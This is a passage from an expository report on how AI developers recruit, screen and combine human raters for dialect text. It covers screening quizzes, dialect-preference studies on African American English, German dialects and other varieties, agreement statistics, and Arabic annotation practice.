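The text came from YouTube comments, Facebook groups, Reddit and regional news. Native speakers first checked whether each comment was in the dialect and rejected 34 percent on average. The similarity to DialectGen's figure is coincidental, because people wrote the sentences rejected here. To pass, a comment had to contain at least one word, grammatical form or sound typical of the dialect, and a panel decided borderline cases. Linguistics students are well suited to applying a rule like this. But the rule also excludes ordinary dialect sentences that look the same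 as the standard, so the collection may show dialect features more uniformly than people's actual writing does.

The students then labelled each comment as subjective or objective and checked its translations into standard Bangla and English. A second person repeated the work on 1,500 comments, and kappa values for agreement on the labels and translations ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. These values do not show whether two speakers would agree that a comment was authentic Sylheti or Chittagonian, the judgment that depends most on knowing the dialect.

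| Project | Who judged | How many | How recruiters checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Native speakers and experts | 2 per dialect (1 for Odia), plus 1 expert per dialect | Home region |
| Painter and colleagues | Native or near-native speakers, apparently including authors | 2 per variety | Self-reported familiarity |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Vendor's raters and separately hired experts | 3 per variety, plus 1 expert in each of 43 | Identity, location and fluency certificate; interview for experts; practice tests in English |
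| Altakrori and colleagues | Vendor's translators, reviewers and adjudicators | A team for each dialect | Native or near-native status; outside speakers scored a sample of the work |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | 17 for five dialects, 2 per pair | Self-identification and a matching ten-item quiz |
| Jawad and colleagues | Linguistics undergraduates | 3 per dialect | "Native/proficient" status; a second person repeated part of the work |

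### How much a pass tells the recruiter

A quiz can be fairly accurate and still admit more outsiders than speakers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to rate AI output in a small dialect and only 10 percent of them speak it. The quiz passes 90 percent of the speakers and 15 percent of everyone else. The second row of the table shows how many people from each group pass, and the third shows how many remain if those people take another test with the same pass rates.

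| Stage | Speakers | Others | Share who speak the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the quiz | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 81 | about 20 | 80% |

After one test, most of the people who passed do not speak the dialect, because there were nine times as many outsiders to begin with. A speaker is six times as likely to pass as an outsider (90 percent versus 15 percent), so each test multiplies the odds that a successful applicant is a speaker by six. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 6 to 9 (40 percent) after the first test, and reach 36 to 9 (80 percent) after the second. The second test also rejects another nine real speakers, a serious loss if the dialect has few.

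The share of applicants who speak the dialect matters as much as the quiz. If the recruiter advertises only in the region and half of the applicants speak the dialect, 86 percent of those who pass a single quiz with the same pass rates will be speakers. Residence is a poor test on its own, but recruiting by residence makes a later quiz much more useful.

The 80 percent figure depends on the second quiz being independent of the first, meaning that an outsider who passed the first is no more likely than any other outsider to pass the second. Real quizzes are seldom independent, because their writers tend to take sentences from the same few published descriptions, and someone who has read those descriptions does well on both. People who speak a neighbouring variety with the same features also pass both. Suppose 60 of the 135 outsiders who passed the first quiz speak such a variety and always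 pass. About 71 outsiders would then pass the second quiz along with the 81 speakers, and only 53 percent of those who passed both would speak the dialect.

Two similar tests can also fail the same speaker for the same reason. A speaker like Jack Greenberg, who denied using positive "anymore", would probably deny it on any written quiz. A different kind of second test adds more, such as a conversation with someone who already knows the dialect. A speaker's neighbour who can recognize "five mile" on a screen may not be able to keep up the dialect through ten minutes of conversation.

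All of this assumes the recruiter knows the pass rates. To estimate them, someone would have to give the quiz to known speakers of the dialect and to known non-speakers. Zhou and colleagues report how many descriptions their raters removed, but not how many applicants failed the quiz or how often outsiders pass it.

### Raters of general chatbot answers

Most people who compare chatbot answers are not rating dialect text, and recruiters have other priorities in choosing them. One of the better-documented projects is HUMAINE, from the recruitment company Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how the project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and compared them on qualities such as communication style and trustworthiness.

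Petrova and colleagues balanced their sample across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and adjusted the results to match census figures. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A language model checked the conversations for signs of low effort, such as one-word or copied messages, and the researchers removed participants who received three warnings.

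None of the 22 groups is based on dialect, so a developer cannot use them to tell how speakers of African American English, Scots or Singlish rated the models. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for dialect, as it was among the Philadelphia court reporters, so the small differences between ethnic groups do not show that dialect has little effect. If participants wrote mainly in standard English and the models replied in it, a developer would learn little about dialect from their choices in any case.

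PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, had already linked people's ratings of chatbots to their backgrounds. Petrova and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers need ratings from a demographically diverse group to make models safe. Knowledge of a variety is a separate requirement, because a sample can match the census and still include nobody who knows East Sutherland Gaelic.

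### Pay, vendors and scarcity

Vendors say they can already supply raters for small varieties. Welo Data's *Multilingual AI Infrastructure*, an undated sales page, advertises a network of more than 500,000 experts that "spans dialects" and agreement of over 90 percent among evaluators in each locale. High agreement does not show that those experts speak the dialects, so a customer would still need to know how the company established that they do.

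Published papers give a little more detail about pay, though usually not the exact rate. Sharma and colleagues paid more than the local minimum wage, and Jawad and colleagues paid more than research assistants usually earn. Whitehouse and colleagues say only that pay followed local regulations. Zhou and colleagues, who give the fullest account, estimated that each judgment took 12 seconds and paid the equivalent of $15 an hour, for a total of 21.84 hours and $327.60. At that rate, interviewing each of the 17 raters for two hours, as long as Jamieson's longest interviews in Shetland, would have cost $510 before paying an interviewer. Careful screening can cost more than the ratings, which helps explain why projects rely on short quizzes and self-description.

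Higher pay does not solve the recruitment problem if very few qualified people are available. Whitehouse and colleagues used their ratings to train an AI judge, used that judge to improve a small language model, and then asked people whether the model had improved. They ran this human check in only 10 of the 47 varieties, choosing widely used ones, such as German, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, where they could be sure of finding qualified native speakers. In those ten, human raters found an average improvement of 0.36 points on the five-point scale, while the lowest estimate from an AI judge was 0.86. In the other 37 varieties, only the AI judges assessed the improvement.

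## What raters are asked to judge

A developer who has found people who know a variety still has to decide what to ask them. A speaker of African American English could reasonably answer four questions about "She be working late" in four different ways:

| Question | A possible answer | What the speaker is judging |
|---|---|---|
| Is this natural? | Yes, people around me say it. | What the community says |
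| Is this correct? | No, my teachers marked it wrong. | A rule, usually from the standard |
| Do you prefer this or "She usually works late"? | The second one, for a work email. | How well it suits a reader and a setting |
| Should a chatbot write this to you? | Only if I ask it to. | How a machine should talk to people |

These answers do not contradict one another, but a developer who asks only the third question and treats the answer as a reply to the first will conclude that "She be working late" is bad African American English. What raters know about a text also affects their judgments. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English.

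### What people say and what a model should write

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) put two of these questions to the same people. The paper describes software that writes conversations between a user and an AI assistant in nine varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Most earlier projects of this kind took grammar rules from eWAVE, which covers 235 features in 77 varieties, and applied them to standard text. This could produce odd results, as when one system had an Irish user write "Thou have any tips" and Irish annotators called "thou" archaic.

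Oh and colleagues had people from each country check the rules. For American, Australian, British and Canadian English, they used one linguist each, all specialists in writing suitable dialect text for language models. For each of the other five varieties, they recruited three native speakers or linguists and followed the majority judgment. They deliberately chose people from different backgrounds, so the three Nigerians were Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and the three Filipinos had Cebuano, Ilocano and Tagalog backgrounds.

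The raters compared pairs of sentences such as "Sarah and I are going to the market" and "Sarah and me are going to the market". They rated how common the second form was in their country, from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). They also answered yes or no to whether a model should itself use the form.

Oh and colleagues told the raters to judge general usage in their country rather than their own speech. This helps prevent one person's habits from being taken as the national norm, but it encourages the kind of guessing that misled the young Shetlanders. A Yoruba speaker from Lagos may know little about how Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria use English. In the varieties with three raters, all three agreed 82.1 percent of the time on whether a feature existed. Their agreement may reflect accurate knowledge or shared assumptions.

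Raters gave very different answers about what people say and what a model should say. Every rater said that people commonly insert "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model should not. For some varieties, raters ruled out as many as 90 percent of the features in the eWAVE atlas for models. On average, their ratings of what people say matched eWAVE for 34 percent of features. When Oh and colleagues counted only the features that raters considered suitable for a model, the match fell to 16 percent.

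Native speakers of six varieties then compared 100 pairs of whole assistant replies per variety. One reply in each pair used all the grammatical features that raters had attributed to people in their country, and the other used only those the raters had approved for models. The speakers chose the reply that better represented how a model should respond in their dialect. On average, they preferred the reply with only approved features in 80.65 percent of pairs and the other reply in 4.23 percent.

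| Variety | Match with eWAVE: what people say | Match with eWAVE: what models should write | Preferred approved features | No clear preference | Preferred all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 42% | 2% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Indian | 18% | 2% | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Irish | 40% | 27% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 41% | 31% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 33% | 7% | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Scottish | 27% | 25% | 74% | 22% | 4% |

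eWAVE and the raters used different criteria for their top grades, so the low match rates do not mean that two thirds of the atlas is wrong. The atlas gives its top grade to features that are "pervasive or obligatory", while Oh and colleagues reserved theirs for features that speakers would sound unnatural without. A pervasive but optional form could therefore get the top grade in the atlas and a 3 from the raters. The 16 percent figure is even weaker evidence about the atlas's accuracy, because eWAVE describes how people speak and makes no recommendations for chatbots. The Australian figures also depend on a single linguist.

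The instructions may have influenced the answers about models. Oh and colleagues told raters that a model should understand forms that are not "proper", but that "it is important that the models respond in a grammatically correct manner". Some raters will have taken "grammatically correct" to mean standard. In a separate comparison with an older system's text, the researchers told raters more directly that users might say "ain't got none" but a model generally should not. The comparison in the table followed a similar procedure, so those speakers may have received the same instructions. Some of the 80.65 percent may therefore reflect what the researchers told them to prefer.

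The replies with all the features were also not very good dialect. The software picks features individually, according to how common each is, so a reply can contain more of them than a person would use at once. In one Australian example, the assistant calls roadside restaurants "your most best bet for, like, authentic" meals and says they will "give youse a real taste of regional cuisines". A speaker could reject that as bad Australian English and still welcome a chatbot that wrote good Australian English. Both versions kept local words and spellings such as "car parks" and "travellers". No reply without dialect grammar was included, so the comparison shows that speakers preferred less dialect grammar to a lot of it, but not whether they would have preferred none.

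### Dialect in text and in speech

The varieties Oh and colleagues studied are all national, and several have their own accepted standard. African American English carries more stigma than these. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), people who use African American English every day tested chatbots that wrote and spoke it.

Finch and colleagues started with 100 ten-turn conversations from an existing dataset, 20 each from customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. Three language models (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) rewrote the chatbot's replies in African American English at low, medium and high strength. The researchers compared the resulting nine text chatbots with one that wrote standard English. Rewriting finished replies kept the content the same, so a difference in ratings was unlikely to come from one chatbot giving better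 advice.

The raters were university students. To qualify, they had to have grown up around African American English and used it for at least five years, and they had to still use it often and in at least three settings, such as with parents or at work. This requirement is stricter than asking people whether they speak a variety, but it still depends on self-description. Twelve students rated the text chatbots on qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness, suitability for the role and whether they would want to use them.

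The standard English chatbot scored highest on every quality, and its lead was largest in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of dialect rose. But the students did not find most of the dialect text offensive, and they rated the low and medium versions about as inoffensive as the standard one.

For the spoken chatbots, Finch and colleagues used software to clone an African American speaker's voice from a short clip in a public collection of interviews. The cloned voice read the replies in standard English and at each strength of dialect. For comparison, a standard American voice read the standard English text. Eight students rated the recordings.

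This time the African American voice reading standard text got the students' best ratings, beating the standard voice on all the conversational qualities. The same voice with a little dialect also scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot. Heavy dialect again scored badly.

The two voices reading standard text can be compared directly because they read the same words. The students therefore had no general objection to a chatbot that sounded African American. But each accent was recorded by only one person, so the students may have liked one person's voice more. The improvements were modest, and few people took part in either test.

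Finch and colleagues suspect that spelling explains much of the dislike of heavy dialect. The versions with the heaviest dialect averaged more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, like "han'" for "hand", and readers can easily take these for mockery. Several raters also said the text sounded like a young man, although the researchers had asked the models to write as a middle-aged woman. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may write the variety better.

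The conversations may also have favoured standard English. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's side, so the user always wrote or spoke standard English. The students judged, for example, a doctor who used African American English with a patient who did not. Many people would find that strange whatever they thought of the dialect. The experiment did not test whether students would like a chatbot that replied in African American English when they used it themselves.

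### What speakers say they want

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They recruited 498 Black Americans who reported using African American English. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A different AI agent offered help during each video, one in African American English and the other in standard English. For each question, participants chose whether to use the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. The agents' suggestions left out the answers, so participants could judge them only by their wording.

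Participants relied slightly more on the standard English agent, trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it overall. The preference was moderate (0.44 standard deviations) and the other differences were small (0.12 to 0.21). These comparisons include only the 399 people who noticed that one agent used African American English. People who missed the dialect, or thought the attempt failed, may have felt differently.

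In a parallel experiment, however, 487 speakers of Queer slang (vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ communities) had no clear preference between the agents and felt more social connection with the one that used slang. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Basoah and colleagues point out that people usually learn Queer slang later in life, while many learn African American English at home as children. An imitation of a home dialect may therefore feel more intrusive.

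Preferences also depend on the setting. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how an AI system should write in several situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Participants could choose always standard English, always African American English, automatic matching of the user's variety, a switch controlled by the user, or no preference. In most situations, the popular choices were standard English and the switch. Participants leaned towards standard English for email and were more willing to accept automatic matching in text messages.

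Raters who want to be able to switch between standard and dialect replies cannot express that by choosing one of two replies. If most raters pick the standard reply, a reward model may learn to favour the standard for everyone, even if many of those raters wanted to choose each time.

Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands. The speakers were keener on technology that understands their dialect than on technology that produces it:

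| Technology | Useful if it understands dialect | Useful if it answers in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Some respondents worried that a machine would not get their local dialect right. Fifty-nine percent opposed spellcheckers for their dialect because they wanted their spelling to show how people talk in their area and did not want software to change it to an arbitrary standard.

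Blaschke and colleagues asked whether each technology would be useful. They considered also asking "Would you use it?" but left that out, partly to keep the survey short. A speaker might think a dialect chatbot would be useful for children who are losing the dialect, but have no wish to use it personally. The 48 and 34 percent figures may therefore overstate personal demand.

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) suggests why speakers may want some features of a variety and not others. Before building a synthetic voice to read standard English text, the team interviewed 17 African American employees of a technology company. The employees liked the idea of being represented, but feared a stereotype and did not want the voice to speak "Ebonics". One said, "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation." Their wishes resemble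 the African American voice with standard grammar that did best in Finch and colleagues' spoken test. The interviewees were professionals imagining a professional product, and people in other jobs might have wanted something else.

### Why speakers choose the standard

Several of these studies found that speakers of a non-standard variety often prefer a machine to write in the standard one. This preference could reflect a considered choice about who should use the variety and when, or years of hearing that the variety is wrong.

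People who speak two varieties switch between them all the time, and it is ordinary for them to use the standard with a bank. They may also feel that the dialect belongs to a community. Smith and colleagues note that people often switch to a non-standard variety to show solidarity with members of their own group, and an AI system is not a member of any group. One of Basoah and colleagues' participants disliked the idea of AI using African American English, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Another said that the agent's language sounded "like a joke and not natural". Both objections could come from someone proud of the variety.

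The Swiss results provide some indirect support for this explanation. Swiss German dialects have high prestige, so stigma should have little effect there. Blaschke and colleagues' Swiss participants were especially keen on assistants that understand dialect, with 87 percent in favour. But the researchers do not report that the Swiss were keener than Germans and Austrians on chatbots that answer in dialect, though they do report this for Low German speakers. With only 46 Swiss participants, the survey may have missed a modest difference.

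There is also evidence of stigma. Another participant in Basoah and colleagues' study said the standard agent sounded "like an intelligent being" and the other sounded as if it did not know "proper English", which is close to a textbook statement of standard-language ideology. A dislike of imitation also cannot explain Bender's results for the missing "is", because the women whom African American English speakers marked down spoke the variety themselves.

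Explicit remarks of this kind were rare, though. Basoah and colleagues classed 1.6 percent of the comments as calling the dialect agent's English improper and 2.6 percent as calling it unserious, while 3.4 percent called it unnatural. Far more people said that the standard agent was easy to understand (15.6 percent) or suitably formal (11.6 percent). These figures may undercount stigma, because someone who has absorbed it may describe it as a preference for clear or professional language.

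The two explanations can both be true of the same person. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have good reason to be careful with African American English at work and at school, where people have discriminated against them for using it. Someone who wants standard English in emails may have learned that preference from such discrimination, and it is still a sensible response to how other people will read the email.

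A developer could learn more by changing one thing at a time:

| What to change | Result that would suggest a choice about style or ownership | Result that would suggest stigma |
|---|---|---|
| The writing: have skilled native speakers write the dialect replies | Ratings rise to about the level of the standard | Raters still find the replies less intelligent |
| The setting: use the same variety in a bank's chat and in a message to a friend | Raters reject dialect only in formal settings | Raters reject it everywhere |
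| The author: tell some raters that a person from the community wrote the reply | Raters accept it from the person but not from a machine | Raters mark it down in both cases |
| The interviewer: have a speaker of the variety run the session | Answers stay the same | Raters become much more accepting |

The test of setting is the weakest of these, because stigma also leads people to use a dialect only with friends. The tests of writing and authorship are better, and a researcher could combine them by showing raters the same well-written reply with different names attached. A longer trial would also help. Finch and colleagues suggest that people expect standard English from technology because they have rarely heard anything else from it. If so, their preference for standard English should weaken after a few weeks of using a chatbot that uses the dialect well.

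Sandoval and colleagues have begun to test how well language models write African American English. They gave 228 Black American annotators the beginnings of real interviews and social media posts, each followed by either the person's own words or a continuation by one of three models. The annotators did not know which they were reading. They rated the models' continuations of the interviews at least as high as the originals for sounding like something a Black American would say, and on average did not find them mocking or offensive. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' African American English can be about as authentic as that in human transcripts.

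Annotators rated GPT-4o mini's continuations higher than real speech for containing features of African American English (1.18 versus 0.18), and higher than real social media posts (0.99 versus -0.57). A model can score well on this question by using more of these features than people do, which is how Oh and colleagues' software produced its oddest replies. Annotators also found Llama 3's continuations of the posts significantly more mocking than the originals. Before using model-written text to test the two explanations, a researcher should ask separately whether the text contains the dialect, whether it sounds natural and whether it exaggerates the dialect.

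Even if careful tests showed that stigma causes much of the preference, a developer would still have to decide whether to follow it. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have shaped to fit unfair circumstances, and they disagree about how much weight these deserve. One view is that a person's wishes count wherever they came from. A speaker who asks for standard English knows how speaking the dialect has disadvantaged them, and a company that insisted on giving them dialect "for their own good" would be another outsider telling them how to speak. The opposing view is that following the preference helps preserve the stigma behind it. If every chatbot writes only the standard, users learn once again that serious information does not come in their variety, and they will keep preferring the standard.

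The first view is more convincing for an individual user's own conversations. If someone asks for standard English, the chatbot should use it. But a majority of raters choosing the standard is not enough reason for a developer to train a model to avoid the dialect with everyone. Those raters said what they would like to read, and other speakers may want something else. The objection to adaptive preferences is stronger when a developer turns a common preference into a rule for people who do not share it.

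### Who sets the target

Smith and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way for a model to treat language varieties. Their taxonomy describes five problems:

- The standard as default: models answer in standard English even when the user writes something else.
- Unequal service: models understand some varieties less well and give their speakers worse answers.
- Stereotyping: models produce caricatures of a variety or demeaning content about its speakers.
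- Appropriation: outsiders and companies profit from a community's language without crediting or paying the community.
- Suppression: models refuse to write in a variety, or filters remove it.

A developer can work on unequal service without deciding how the model should write, because almost everyone wants to be understood. The other problems involve trade-offs. A model that never writes African American English cannot caricature it or help an outsider impersonate its speakers, but it reinforces the standard as the default and fails users who ask for the variety. A model that writes the variety freely avoids those two problems but risks caricature and impersonation. Better writing would reduce the caricature but could make impersonation easier.

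No measurement can show which of these harms is worse, so the decision depends on whose priorities count. A few companies now decide, sometimes without meaning to. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) says that preference training favours matching a user's British spelling over matching stigmatised varieties, but Smith and colleagues describe no decision by speakers to treat varieties this way. They recommend that developers test for harms related to language variety and publish the results, that funders support communities in building their own datasets and models, and that companies using a variety give its community real power over how they use it.

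Their examples show that this can work. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned organization in New Zealand, held a competition in which speakers recorded more than 300 hours of Māori. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and set its own rules for protecting the data. Smith and colleagues are less happy with a project in which 40 volunteers helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4 in Icelandic. The model improved, but it is unclear whether Icelandic speakers will share in the profits. Smith and colleagues also say that a community may refuse to take part.

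Māori and Icelandic speakers have broadcasters, government bodies and other organizations that can negotiate for them, but speakers of a non-standard variety often have none. No office represents everyone who speaks African American English, and a developer who looked for a representative might end up with whichever group was best organized. An employee in Pinhanez and colleagues' study raised a similar problem, asking how a single voice could stand for all the ways African Americans speak.

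Members of a community also disagree with one another, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. In the German survey, 59 percent opposed dialect spellcheckers, but 25 percent wanted them. About a third of the participants said they were actively involved in preserving their dialect, and this group was more in favour of chatbots and voice assistants that write in dialect. Such people are the most likely to volunteer for an advisory panel, so a panel could easily recommend more dialect than most speakers want. Platzgummer and colleagues also warn that community review can become a kind of internal policing in which one faction decides what counts as "authentic" or "correct".

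These are good reasons for care in how a community decides, but not for leaving the decision to a company, which faces the same disagreements and can ignore them more easily. Letting each user choose a variety avoids some of the conflict and matches what many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants asked for. Someone still has to choose the default and decide which versions of the dialect to offer.

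Smith and colleagues recommend that national AI projects state openly which languages come first, why, and who took part in the decision. Developers could do the same for dialects by publishing the default, the question they put to speakers and how many disagreed, so that speakers who want something different know what to challenge.

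## Checking and combining judgments without a reference grammar

Even if raters know the variety and understand the question, a developer needs a way to check their answers. Without a grammar or dictionary, the only check may be other raters' answers. Many projects therefore report how often raters agreed and treat the majority's answer as correct. Neither practice protects against a mistake that most raters share.

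### Measuring agreement

Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so statisticians correct agreement for chance. If A is the share of sentences on which raters agreed and C is the share on which they would agree by luck, then:

agreement coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate C. For yes/no judgments:

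- Cohen's kappa compares two raters. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the sentences, C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
- Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters. A is the share of pairs of raters who agree about a sentence, averaged over all sentences, and C = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all answers that are "yes".
- Gwet's AC1 handles two or more raters and uses C = 2p(1 − p).

The choice matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 sentences and disagree about ten, each accepting five that the other rejects.

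| | Half the sentences seem good | Nearly all seem good |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the right-hand column, each rater accepts 95 sentences. Two people who accepted 95 percent of sentences at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so 90 percent agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero, or worse than chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case in which three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

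It is doubtful that AC1 is always appropriate for dialect raters, although Zec and colleagues suggest that it may always be appropriate. In the right-hand column of the table, the raters never reject the same sentence, so there is no evidence that either can recognize a bad one. In the medical example, one evaluator put all 57 trials in the same category. A low kappa is a useful warning in such cases, and a developer can avoid the problem by including plenty of bad sentences.

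Published coefficients are also hard to compare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 values with kappa values, so the kappa of 0.89 for the Hindi and Odia dialect translators should not be compared directly with the AC1 of 0.44 for the Northern British raters. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the statisticians who proposed such labels acknowledged that they were arbitrary.

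Agreement coefficients don't show why raters agreed. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Two independent raters who are each right 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions will agree on the wrong answer 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The percentage is higher if they have the same bias, and two raters who were always wrong would agree perfectly. Kappa is therefore 1 both for two speakers of African American English who accept every good sentence with habitual "be" and for two outsiders who reject all of those sentences, provided that each pair also agrees about the rest of the test.

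### Agreement about Arabic dialects

Arabic offers unusually good evidence about agreement between judges on non-standard text. Schools across the Arab world teach Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak regional dialects that differ from it and from one another, and they increasingly write these dialects on social media. Researchers building Arabic datasets have often given texts to any available Arabic speakers, whatever dialect they spoke.

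Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, tested whether this practice affects agreement. They collected 15 sets of annotations in which people had labelled sentences for traits such as sarcasm, hate speech or sentiment. They used software to score each sentence from 0 (standard) to 1 (strongly dialectal) and sorted the sentences into ten groups by score. They then calculated how often all of a sentence's annotators had agreed in each group.

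In eight of the 12 datasets that were not about identifying dialects, annotators' agreement fell clearly as the sentences moved away from the standard. In the three datasets where annotators identified the dialect, they agreed more about strongly dialectal sentences than about mildly dialectal ones. Having many local forms makes a sentence harder for an outsider to understand but makes its dialect easier to identify.

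The fall was most consistent for sentences that the majority had called neutral, inoffensive or not sarcastic. Keleg and colleagues suggest that people need to understand a whole sentence to judge it inoffensive, but may need to recognize only one insult to judge it offensive. Three annotators labelled a strongly dialectal comment as hate speech, perhaps because it contained a phrase meaning "you insect" that any Arabic speaker would recognize. They may have been right, but they could have agreed without understanding the rest of the comment.

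Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they could not show directly that outsiders caused the fall. They cite two earlier studies that support this explanation. One found that annotators were more lenient about possible hate speech in their own dialect, and the other found that they were better at identifying sarcasm in their own dialect. The researchers recommend sending strongly dialectal sentences to speakers of that dialect first and letting any Arabic speaker label sentences close to the standard. This would save the time of dialect speakers, who are scarce, as long as the label doesn't depend on small differences between the dialect and the standard.

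Even raters from the same country agree only partly on whether a text could be in one of its dialects. In *NADI 2024*, Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues (2024) describe a competition for software that identifies Arabic dialects. To create the test material, they hired three native speakers from each of ten countries to judge 1,120 tweets. The raters answered "yes", "not sure" or "no" to whether each tweet could have come from someone who speaks one of their country's dialects. A tweet counted as valid for a country if one rater said "yes" and at least one other said "yes" or "not sure". Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.52 for Yemen to 0.69 for Egypt among the nine countries with complete results.

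The Egyptian raters all came from Cairo, while the Algerians, whose kappa was 0.56, came from different regions. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues suggest that such differences in recruitment partly explain the range of kappa scores. If so, a developer who hired only people from the capital could raise kappa but learn less about how people speak across the country. For example, three people from Cairo might all reject a sentence that is ordinary in southern Egypt.

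Asking people to reconsider can also raise agreement. The organizers returned some of the disputed tweets to the raters with feedback. In one batch of 224 tweets, the Moroccans' kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.81, and the number of tweets they accepted by vote rose from 28 to 53. The raters may have understood the question better the second time, or given in to one another. In later batches, reconsidering raised agreement but hardly changed the verdicts.

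Raters from different countries can also give different answers without disagreeing. If a Syrian and a Yemeni each say that a tweet could come from their own country, both may be right. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, hired three more raters each from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, for a total of 33 people from 11 countries, and grouped the countries into five regions. Of the 978 dialect tweets that were valid in at least one country, 56 percent were valid in more than one region and about 12 percent in all five.

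Many datasets nevertheless give each sentence a single dialect label. Using the same tweets, Keleg and colleagues calculate that if someone chose each label at random from the valid regions, a perfect judge who had to name one region would match only about 63 percent of the labels. A developer who scored that judge against these labels would conclude that more than a third of the judgments were wrong.

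People also disagree about how dialectal a sentence is when it is valid in several dialects. For tweets valid in both Morocco and Saudi Arabia, Moroccan raters' scores averaged 0.29 lower than Saudi raters' on a scale from 0 to 1. With three raters per country, this could be a difference between individuals. But the gap between north-west African raters and those further east was too large to attribute to chance, so averaging such scores hides a real difference in how people see their dialects.

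### How a majority can reject a good sentence

When raters disagree, a developer has to choose an answer, and the simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dialect speaker rejects a valid dialect sentence 5 percent of the time, an outsider rejects it 60 percent of the time, and each person decides independently.

A panel of two outsiders and one speaker will reject the sentence if both outsiders reject it, whatever the speaker says. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The panel will also reject it if the speaker and exactly one outsider do, which adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.024. The total chance of rejection is about 38 percent.

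| Panel | Chance of rejecting a valid sentence |
|---|---|
| One speaker | 5% |
| Three speakers | 0.7% |
| Two speakers and one outsider | 6% |
| One speaker and two outsiders | 38% |
| Three outsiders | 65% |

Adding two outsiders to a single speaker makes the panel nearly eight times as likely to reject a valid sentence. Hiring more people helps only if the panel includes enough speakers. With these numbers, the average rater rejects a valid sentence more than half the time when outsiders make up more than about 82 percent of the panel. Above that share, increasing the panel's size makes it more likely to be wrong.

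The independence assumption is optimistic, because outsiders who went to similar schools will tend to reject the same sentences. A panel also needs to reject bad sentences, and the table doesn't show how well each panel would do that. For example, three young Shetlanders might all accept a sentence that no older speaker would say.

### Weighting raters by agreement

A developer who knew which raters were best could give their answers more weight. Anthropologists and psychologists developed cultural consensus theory to identify such people without an answer key. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) is meant to help researchers who get conflicting answers when they ask people about an unfamiliar culture. The idea is that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who don't, because the latter have to guess.

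The model gives each person a competence, D, the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know, they guess. It also makes three assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer that applies to everyone.
- People answer independently, so they resemble one another only because they know the same things.
- All the questions are equally difficult.

For a yes/no question, suppose two raters have competences D₁ and D₂. With probability D₁D₂ both know the answer, so they match. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and they match half the time. The probability of a match, m, is therefore:

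m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

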